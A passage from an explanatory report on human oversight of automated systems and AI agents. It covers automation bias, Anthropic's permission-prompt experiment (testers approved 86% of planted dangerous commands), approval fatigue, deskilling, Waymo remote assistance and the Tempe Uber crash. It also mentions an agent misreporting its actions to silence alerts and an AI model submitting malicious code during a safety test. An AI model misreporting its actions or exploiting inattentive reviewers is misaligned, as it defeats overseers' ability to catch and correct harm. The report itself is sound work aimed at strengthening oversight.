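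An organisation can earn some credit by making the human's task simpler. Working out why an agent is behaving strangely may take hours, but halting it whenever a particular alert sounds is a defined response that staff can practise. Under OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing alerts, for example, staff do not have to understand a fault before they halt the process. The credit would cover only failures that trigger the alert, and only if the alert does not depend on the agent's own account of its actions. Otherwise, an agent that misreports its actions would stop the alert from sounding, as the stuck gauge did at Buncefield.

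## What experiments show about people supervising automation

In the drills at chemical plants, a card told the operator that an alarm had sounded, but someone who supervises an autopilot or an AI agent usually has to notice the problem themselves, after long stretches in which the system has worked correctly. Experiments on this task are mostly discouraging, though people do much better in some conditions than in others.

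### Why reliable automation is hard to supervise

Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that automation leaves an operator two kinds of task, "to monitor" or "to take over" (quoted in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*). Both tasks get harder as the automation improves.

If a supervisor checks 100 actions a day and the system gets one in ten wrong, the supervisor finds about ten errors a day and has good reason to keep looking. If the system gets one in 10,000 wrong, an error occurs about once in 100 days, and attention drifts because nearly every check finds nothing. Understanding also fades, because a person who only watches no longer has to plan each step, as they would by hand, and just compares the displays with what they normally show. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* adds that operators can lose manual skills and come to feel distant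 from the system.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* calls the result the "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively. Better automation can still be safer overall. A system that needs intervention twice a year, with a supervisor who misses one demand in ten, causes 0.2 harmful events a year. If an upgrade cuts the demands to one in 50 years, the system will cause 0.02 a year even if the supervisor misses every one. But an assessor who assumes that the supervisor's catch rate is unchanged after the upgrade will overestimate how much of the safety comes from the supervisor.

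Reliability also encourages automation bias, in which people can follow a machine's bad advice or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience weakened the effect but did not remove it. In a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

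### Better routine work, worse recovery

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarizes Onnasch's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies that compared higher and lower degrees of automation. With more automation, routine performance improved and people's workload fell. But when the automation failed, people who had been using more of it performed worse, and they had been less aware of what was going on. Psychologists call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The losses seemed most likely when the automation chose the action instead of only analysing information, for example by deciding which of two aircraft should climb instead of pointing out that their paths converge.

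Most of that evidence came from laboratories, and few of the participants did the job for a living. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. With more automation, the crews were more aware of the situation and handled failures no worse.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not test the lumberjack effect, because the automation itself did not fail. It guided crews through test procedures and kept working while a valve in the plant failed to close. A working aid might well help people deal with a broken valve. They also pointed out that only eight crews took part in each condition, and that the operators' own ratings did show the expected out-of-the-loop problems. The first objection is strong, but it only removes evidence against the effect.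 Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled whether the effect holds for professionals in complex workplaces.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a later laboratory test that found part of the effect. In the test, 204 students directed simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft that might come too close to each other, and for the other half, it moved the aircraft apart itself. In both groups, it missed six of the 30 conflicts, which the participants had to catch. Both groups caught about the same share of these, but the group with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer.

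Whether 12 seconds matters depends on the time available. It is a small part of the 12 minutes before the overheating reactor bursts, but a car on a motorway travels more than 350 metres in 12 seconds. The experiment was also an easy test of alertness, because the automation missed one conflict in five. Participants therefore had more reason to stay alert than a supervisor whose system has not failed for months.

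### The permission-prompt study

AI agents have made it possible to test human approval on a much larger scale. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask its user before running each command that could change something. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it would replace most of those prompts with an automatic classifier, an AI model that reads each proposed action and blocks dangerous ones. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the experiment behind that decision.

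A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded whether each tester approved the command, and Anthropic ran the classifier on the same commands.

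The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other combinations follow from its totals:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

In the example of a system with two demands a year, a supervisor who misses 86.4% of them reduces harmful events from 2.0 to 1.73 a year.

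The right-hand column shows that testers blocked six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, or about 5%. They blocked nearly 15% of the ones it caught. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well, so an assessor who multiplied the two failure rates as if they were independent would overestimate how much a person adds as a second check. Six is a small number, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance.

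People also got worse during a session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue and habit are the obvious explanations, but some of the fall could also arise because people who click quickly get through more prompts and may be over-represented among those who reached 50. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the timing of the dangerous commands.

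The study has other limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command had destroyed a database. They may also have known too little about the environment to recognize what a command would damage. But knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful than usual. The experiment covers one kind of task, and Anthropic, which ran it, was about to make the classifier the default. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The 13.6% figure applies to typical testers in that setting, and a careful engineer guarding a live system may do far better.

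### Approvals in ordinary work

Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of whole plans, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are presumably safe, so the 3% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous ones. Anthropic takes the higher rate for plans as a sign that people look harder at them. That is likely, although people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different feature.

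Users often never see a permission prompt. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point bypassed all permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that human review was a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of the reports, users had allowed all actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files, so the user could not make an informed choice. People write such reports after something has gone wrong, so the figures can't show how often review succeeds.

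*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that users may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Repeated approval is therefore not reliable evidence of trust, and an organisation that sees its approval rate rise could mistake users' growing fatigue for an improvement in the agent.

Experienced people do more than click on prompts, though. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, including 12 from Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They also took shortcuts, such as treating code as correct because it had passed its tests. According to Mitchell and colleagues, developers also assumed that an agent would do what its plan described. Someone who studies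 the plan and then stops watching will catch a bad plan but will not notice if the agent departs from a good one.

### Whether a person improves the result

A person can catch many of a system's errors and still make it worse overall by vetoing good decisions. To find out whether people help, researchers compare how well the person alone, the AI alone and the two together perform.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

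The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same experiment, in which the AI was equally accurate:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
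| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

One proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the machine, while people who are bad at it do so in the wrong places. This is a problem for human oversight, because organisations tend to automate most heavily where the machine is already better than people.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears if the analysis includes only studies from 2022–23, but a newer and larger analysis found it again. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they fell short of the better of the person and the AI by 0.35. The 2024 finding that combinations gain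 where people are the stronger partner is less clear in the new data, where combinations beat people alone by a wide margin only when the AI was stronger. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong.

These experiments mostly measure average performance, but safety depends on the worst errors, so the results don't prove that people are useless as a safeguard. For example, a system might make 1,000 decisions, ten of them harmful. Its supervisor stops five of the harmful ones and needlessly reverses 20 good ones, which does little harm. Accuracy falls from 99% to 97.5%, which would count as a loss in a meta-analysis, even though the supervisor stopped half the harmful decisions. An assessor therefore has to consider how much harm mistaken overrides do. It may be trivial if an override delays a refund, but serious if a pilot takes over from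 a working autopilot near the ground.

### Loss of skill

A supervisor who has to take over must be able to do the job. The most discussed recent evidence on whether people keep that ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools now mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study included only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced an AI tool and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

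This was not a randomized trial, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as workload. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool was introduced (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Doctors may have looked less carefully because they were busier.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they had the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's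 results after the AI differed significantly from those before it, but some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, which makes a small change hard to detect.

The two studies may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. That would be good news for a hospital that plans to stop using AI, but it is less useful to a risk assessor, because automation usually fails while people are still in the habit of relying on it, which is closer to the Polish situation. One study shows a decline under those conditions, but the decline has another plausible explanation, so loss of skill is a real possibility of unknown size.

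Mitchell and colleagues take a stronger view in their position paper on AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Besides the loss of attention and skill, they describe a feedback loop in which companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. Tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, so training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next supervisor's job harder.

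The loop is plausible but has not yet been measured. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorize actions in a long plan that is already under way. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The Norwegian trial gives the objection some support, at least for a skill that people keep practising by hand, but people get no such practice when they hand a whole task to an agent.

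### When people catch more errors

In a preregistered experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had to decide on each action approved 96 of the 238 that went beyond what the agent should have done and refused the rest, about 60%. That is more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers blocked. Seeing seven such actions each, instead of the one that each of Anthropic's testers saw, may have kept them suspicious. But the actions and the setting also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from frequency.

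The 39% rejection rate for plans and the decline over a session both suggest that asking people less often, and about more important things, should help. Microsoft has argued for sending only uncertain or high-impact actions to a human, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). But the benefit may be limited, because Anthropic's testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. It also depends on how an organisation reduces the number of questions. In the first sample of the permission-policy experiment, people who wrote their own rules in advance about what the agent could do blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked every time.

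People also need information that isn't in the agent's request. Deleting a folder is harmless only if there is a backup, but the command looks the same either way. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a problem that agents add to the older ones with security warnings. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. It is best if this information comes from a source independent of the agent, since a supervisor who relies on the agent's summary will share its mistakes.

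The order of work can also help keep a person's judgement independent of the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having people record their own judgement before they see the machine's, as the doctor does when the brain-scan algorithm acts as a true second reader. Another possibility is to give the person and the machine different parts of the job, and combinations that did this performed better in the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. That comparison was exploratory, so the kinds of task in those experiments might explain the difference.

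Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, give supervisors practice and also test them. Supervisors who know that some requests are deliberately wrong have a reason to keep checking, and those who miss one can be given a break or retrained. Mitchell and colleagues also want people to do the underlying task regularly without AI, so that they can still recognize good work.

Organisations can also monitor attention. Supervisors may be paying less attention if their review time shrinks while their approval rate stays the same, or if they spend no longer reviewing the agent's work when it gets more complex. The air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues gives some evidence that a supervisor's condition predicts mistakes. Participants rated their workload and fatigue from 1 to 10 every three minutes. For each point that their workload rose above their own average, they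 were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the automation missed. For each point of fatigue above their average, they were 1.4 times less likely to do so. But an earlier study by the same group found no effect of workload, so these ratings aren't yet a reliable warning. Monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and people who know that their employer times them can leave a prompt open without reviewing it.

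Most of these measures are sensible extensions of findings in psychology, but few have been tested with AI agents. An organisation that adopts them can reasonably hope for a better catch rate, but it still has to measure the actual rate.

### Using a laboratory catch rate

A catch rate is specific to the people, the task, and the kind and frequency of errors in the experiment. Two experiments on approving an agent's actions found rates of 13.6% and 60%, so an assessor cannot safely copy either figure into a risk assessment. Even the lower figure may not be the worst case. People with their own data at stake may be more careful than paid testers, but they also face far rarer errors, over months instead of one session.

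Comparisons within an experiment are more likely to carry over to other settings than the percentages themselves. If approvers will see hundreds of prompts a day, the fall from 17% to 5% is a reason to assume they will do worse by the afternoon, whatever their rate in the morning. An assessor should then use a figure for long sessions rather than the overall average.

A decision can be clear even when the figures are uncertain. The rule from the first example requires an automatic cut-off if a system with two demands a year would cause more than 0.5 harmful events a year. The system would cause 1.73 with a supervisor like Anthropic's testers and about 0.8 with one like the people in the permission-policy experiment, so it needs the cut-off whichever experiment is more realistic. To do without it, the organisation would have to show that its own supervisors catch at least 75% of demands.

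An organisation could test how often a supervisor misses errors by planting some. Someone who misses a quarter of them would catch 11 in a row only about 4% of the time, so a run of 11 is fairly good evidence of a lower miss rate. Similar evidence for a miss rate below one in ten, the usual figure for an operator answering an alarm, requires a run of 29. The planted errors must be as hard to spot as real ones, and the supervisor must not know when to expect them. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which helps keep people alert, so the organisation can no longer rely on the result if it stops planting them after the assessment.

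## The human's place in the team

A supervisor's catch rate, measured with planted errors, applies only to the job they were doing when tested. It no longer applies if the organisation then gives them 20 machines to watch instead of one. A risk assessment that records only that "a human is present" therefore leaves out what the person can see, what they may decide and how much time they have.

### Six roles

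| Role | What the person can see | What the person may decide | Time for each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, such as a test driver in an automated car | The road and the car's controls | Whether to take over, at any moment | Seconds |
| Approver, such as the manager who signs off refunds | The request and any evidence that comes with it | Yes or no to that request | As long as the system waits, though a queue may build up |
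| Supervisor of many machines | A summary of all of them, or one in detail | Whether to pause or redirect any of them | A small share of the shift for each machine |
| Remote assistant, such as someone who helps driverless taxis | Pictures from the vehicle that asked for help | Advice on the vehicle's question | Seconds, once the request arrives |
| Commander | Reports from other people | Whether the whole operation starts, continues or ends | Minutes to days |
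| Outside reviewer, such as an auditor | Records or finished work | Whether to accept the work or demand changes | Days or weeks, often after the harm |

A person with authority over an autonomous system doesn't always have a good view of what it is doing. A commander can cancel an entire operation but may be relying on an hour-old report. A remote assistant gets live pictures, but usually only after the vehicle requests help, which it won't do if its software mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. An assessor can therefore credit the assistant only for trouble that the vehicle detects.

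People outside the team sometimes prevent harm too. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an AI model submitted malicious code to a real software project, and the project's maintainer became an unplanned safeguard. The maintainer could refuse the code but had no power over the model. An assessor could not have counted on this safeguard in advance, because nobody had given the maintainer the job or checked that they had time for it, and another project's maintainer might be less careful.

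### How many machines one person can handle

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate how many robots one person can operate at once, which they call fan-out. The estimate depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and on interaction effort, which is roughly how long each contact takes:

**fan-out = neglect time ÷ time per contact + 1**

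Suppose each delivery robot can run alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of the operator's help. The fan-out, or the number of robots one operator can handle, is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. The operator helps one robot, spends nine minutes helping the other nine, and returns to the first just as it needs help again.

The two times affect each other. An operator with more robots has to remember what each one was doing, so every contact takes longer. If contacts with the delivery robots took two minutes instead of one, the fan-out would fall to 9 ÷ 2 + 1 = 5.5. Neglect time also depends on the surroundings and on trust, since an operator who distrusts a robot steps in sooner. A designer can raise neglect time by making the robot slower, but this doesn't increase the amount of work done. Olsen and Goodrich therefore suggest measuring fan-out directly, by giving someone more robots than they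 can manage and counting how many are working effectively at any moment.

Fan-out measures productivity, so it needs care in a safety assessment. Neglect time ends when the robot stops making good progress, but a robot can make good progress towards its destination while on course to hit a child. The formula also leaves the operator no spare time, because it assumes that the robots will need help one after another.

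### When several machines need help at once

Suppose one remote assistant covers 20 vehicles, and each needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that none needs help at a given moment is 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%. The chance that exactly one does is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹, or 16.5%. Two or more need help at once the remaining 1.7% of the time, or about ten minutes in a ten-hour day, and at least one of them has to wait.

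A vehicle that needs help 1% of the time has a neglect time 99 times as long as its contacts, so under the fan-out formula the assistant could handle 100 vehicles. With that many, two or more would need help at once about 26% of the time. The real figure would be higher because vehicles already waiting add to the queue.

These calculations fail if something makes many vehicles need help at the same time. Suppose that during a power cut each of the 20 vehicles needs help 20% of the time. Two or more then need help at once 93% of the time, and an average of four need it at any moment, so one assistant can never clear the queue. Yet if power cuts last only ten hours a year, they raise the yearly average for each vehicle from 1% to 1.02%, and an assessor who worked from that average would see almost no difference.

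### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, designs them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Its taxis passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, though, a taxi sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

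In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) explains how this went wrong. Some lights were out by noon, but the taxis had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and the answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the vehicle drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo knows of two vehicles that emergency workers moved by hand.

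The confirmation requests had worked in smaller power cuts, which gave false reassurance about a larger one. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. The same event can therefore make vehicles need help and cut them off from the people who provide it, although Waymo blames the delays on the backlog of requests.

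Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so someone might have to free particular vehicles first. That is hard for remote assistants who deal with each vehicle separately. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Waymo's timeline supports his view, since nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service.

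Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that vehicles there ask for confirmation less often. This shortens the queue partly by removing a human check that Waymo had introduced as a precaution when its service was young, so the vehicles become more autonomous in practice.

Another solution is to match the number of vehicles to the staff available. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, monitors how busy its remote staff are and can take vehicles out of service, call in more staff or transfer work to another centre. It described this in a reply to US Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies about remote assistance in February 2026. His office published the reply with one from the driverless truck company Aurora (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

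### What the staffing ratios leave out

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one for every 43 vehicles, though not every vehicle is on the road at once. China required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but has since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

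Waymo's vehicles probably do handle most situations alone on an ordinary day, as Human Progress concludes from the company's ratio of assistants to vehicles, but the ratio can't show whether there are enough assistants for a day when many vehicles need help at once. If each of 3,000 vehicles needed help 1% of the time, an average of 30 would need it at once, and 70 assistants could cope. At 3%, the average would be 90, which is more than they could handle. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Markey has asked federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

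The companies also give their remote staff different powers. Most let staff only advise the vehicle, which can reject the advice. Tesla lets its staff drive a vehicle directly as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped vehicle off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but said in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training.

Markey's office worries about connection delays, which range from 0.1 to at least 0.3 seconds each way. These delays matter if a person is driving the vehicle remotely, because at 10 miles per hour it moves about 2.7 metres with a 0.3-second delay each way. When a vehicle is stopped and waiting for advice, the wait for a free assistant matters much more. A message typically takes a quarter of a second to travel between a Waymo vehicle and the company's staff in the Philippines, while a two-minute stop lasts 480 times as long.

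Aurora's solution is not to rely on remote staff for safety at all. If nobody responds to one of its trucks, the truck should still be able to pull off the road safely, according to Interiano, an Aurora executive. An assessor of that design would give the remote staff no credit for preventing crashes, and a slow response would only cause a delay. But a stopped vehicle can block a street, as happened in San Francisco, and hold up an ambulance even if its own passengers are safe.

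Remote staff can also introduce errors. According to Markey's office, an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The vehicle was supposed to catch bad advice, but vehicles often request help because their software is uncertain, which is when it is least able to detect a wrong answer.

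### Adding a second person

An organisation that doubts its reviewer can add a second. If each reviewer misses one harmful request in ten and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful requests. But the two may have the same training and read the same misleading summary, and each may relax because the other is checking. In reliability engineering, dependence is the degree to which one person's failure makes another's more likely.

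The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann published for US nuclear regulators in 1983, has five levels of dependence. Each has a formula for the probability that the second person fails when the first has failed, where *p* is the second person's usual probability of failure.

| Dependence | Chance that the second person also fails | If *p* = 0.1 | Both fail, if each usually fails 10% of the time |
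|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 0.10 | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*) ÷ 7 | 0.23 | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + *p*) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 10% |

At high dependence, the second reviewer at most halves the number of missed requests. Making that reviewer more careful hardly helps, because the formula never puts their chance of missing a request the first reviewer missed below one half. At moderate dependence the minimum is one seventh, so a second reviewer can't reduce the risk by a factor of ten. Dependence also matters more when both reviewers are reliable. Two reviewers who each miss one request in 100 would both miss one in 10,000 if they were independent, but about one in 200 at high dependence.

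The formulas are conventions, and the analyst has to judge which level applies. In SPAR-H, which uses the same five levels, the choice depends on whether the two people are in the same crew, work in the same place, act close together in time and rely on the same information.

In Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, testers missed 94.8% of the dangerous commands that an AI classifier also missed. Roughly compared, this is closer to the 93.2% predicted by the formula for high dependence than to the 86.4% expected if the testers and the classifier were independent. An organisation can try to reduce dependence by giving its reviewers different information.

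### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had an operator in the driver's seat. Until a few months earlier, Uber had put a second person in each test car.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds:

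| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives itself at about 45 mph | Looks down towards a phone that is streaming a video |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but never identifies her as one | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency and holds back its response for one second | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Has not taken control |
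| 0.02 | Still heading for the pedestrian | Starts to steer away |

Uber had built in the one-second pause to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the operator take over if the danger was real. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash, the system would not brake hard to make it less severe. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-installed Volvo emergency braking because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

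Uber was therefore relying on one person to prevent the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, enough to stop the car or at least slow it. But this operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and attention fades during uneventful work like this.

The second person in Uber's test cars had used a laptop to follow the car's path and record unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber gave this job to the person in the driver's seat, who could now do it on a tablet. Uber said the change allowed it to run more test cars. The change also meant that the only person watching the road sometimes had to look away.

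An assessor would not have given the second person full credit as a safeguard, because someone looking at a laptop may also miss a pedestrian. But the NTSB also describes the second person as a reminder of the operator's responsibilities. Watching a video for a whole trip is harder with a colleague in the next seat. THERP's formulas omit this benefit because they cover only how one person's failure affects another's, not how a colleague's presence can prevent the first failure.

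Managers could also have checked on operators, because every car had a camera facing the operator. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used the recordings to catch 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. But it seldom looked at recordings unless someone reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, left Volvo's emergency braking on and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

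### Finding weak points between people and machines

In Tempe, the car's design depended on an attentive operator, and the operator had come to depend on the car. The method that Larwood and colleagues applied to air traffic control aims to find such problems before anyone builds the system. It treats the person and the machine as two loops, each of which observes, makes sense of what it has observed, decides and acts. The loops may run at very different speeds. The analysis has five steps:

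1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side.
2. Mark every point where one passes information to the other.
3. Go through a general list of possible failures at each point.
4. Turn these into specific failures of the system in question.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Some of the questions in step 3 concern the person, who might use the machine's output as its designer intended, use it wrongly or ignore it. Others concern the machine, such as whether a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output, whether the machine reports a confidence level, and whether it can handle situations slightly outside those it was designed for.

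In the air traffic example, one possible failure is that the tool keeps changing its recommended landing sequence. Small fluctuations in the data might cause this, and the controller can't keep up with the changes. A designer could reduce the problem by having the tool keep its current sequence unless a new one is clearly better.

The same analysis applies to the San Francisco power cut. The weak point is the request for confirmation, and the failure is a late answer. A late answer leaves a taxi standing at a junction, adding to traffic that can trap other taxis, which may then request help themselves. An analyst who considered only one taxi and one assistant would miss how the problem spreads through the fleet.

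The method has other limits. Larwood and colleagues demonstrate it on an invented system and leave the details of the tracing to the analyst. The method also gives no probabilities, so an assessor would still have to estimate how often each failure happens.

In their 2014 work on "coactive design", Johnson and colleagues offer a simpler test of whether people and machines can work together. Each partner should be observable (the other can see its state and intentions), predictable (the other can rely on what it will do) and directable (the other can influence it).

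Uber's car was directable, because the operator could take the wheel at any time. It was much less observable, because its software kept reclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, but gave the operator no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact. It was also hard to predict, because whether it braked hard depended on whether it calculated that braking would prevent the crash. The operator was not observable to the car, which could not detect that nobody was watching the road.

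These three properties are too general to serve as specifications. Mavridou and colleagues started their taxonomy of teamwork requirements from a NASA standard with more concrete requirements, such as notifying people when the automation changes mode. They chose it over an earlier framework organised around properties such as observability, because that framework's requirements were deliberately generic. Their taxonomy also covers systems that detect when an operator is tired and adjust the work, which would help make the person observable to the machine.

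### Who takes the blame

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to this ranking. He argues that dozens of routine trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and that the phrase "automation complacency" implies that the fault lies in the operator's mind. The ranking affects how people understand the crash, even though the NTSB's findings do not assign legal blame.

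The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the human nearest to a failed automated system takes the blame, even if that human had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

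One reply is that clear roles preserve accountability. If nobody has a definite duty to watch the road, nobody has failed when a car hits someone, and companies would have less reason to train or supervise their operators. Uber's operator had that duty. She had completed the company's training, and its policy banned phones. She also had some control, since she would probably have had time to act if she had been watching.

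Management needs clear roles too. At the time of the crash, Uber's test programme had no safety department, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience in safety management. The operator had no say in whether one person per car was enough or whether Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and Uber had no dedicated safety manager to review those decisions. It later created a separate safety department under someone with a background in safety.

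Blame should therefore depend on what the person could see, what they had the power to decide and how much time they had, just as credit does. A company that accepts a failure rate of one in ten also accepts that a trained, conscientious operator will sometimes fail to intervene when needed. When that happens, the people who approved that rate share responsibility for the result.

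## How standards and scoring schemes produce a risk class

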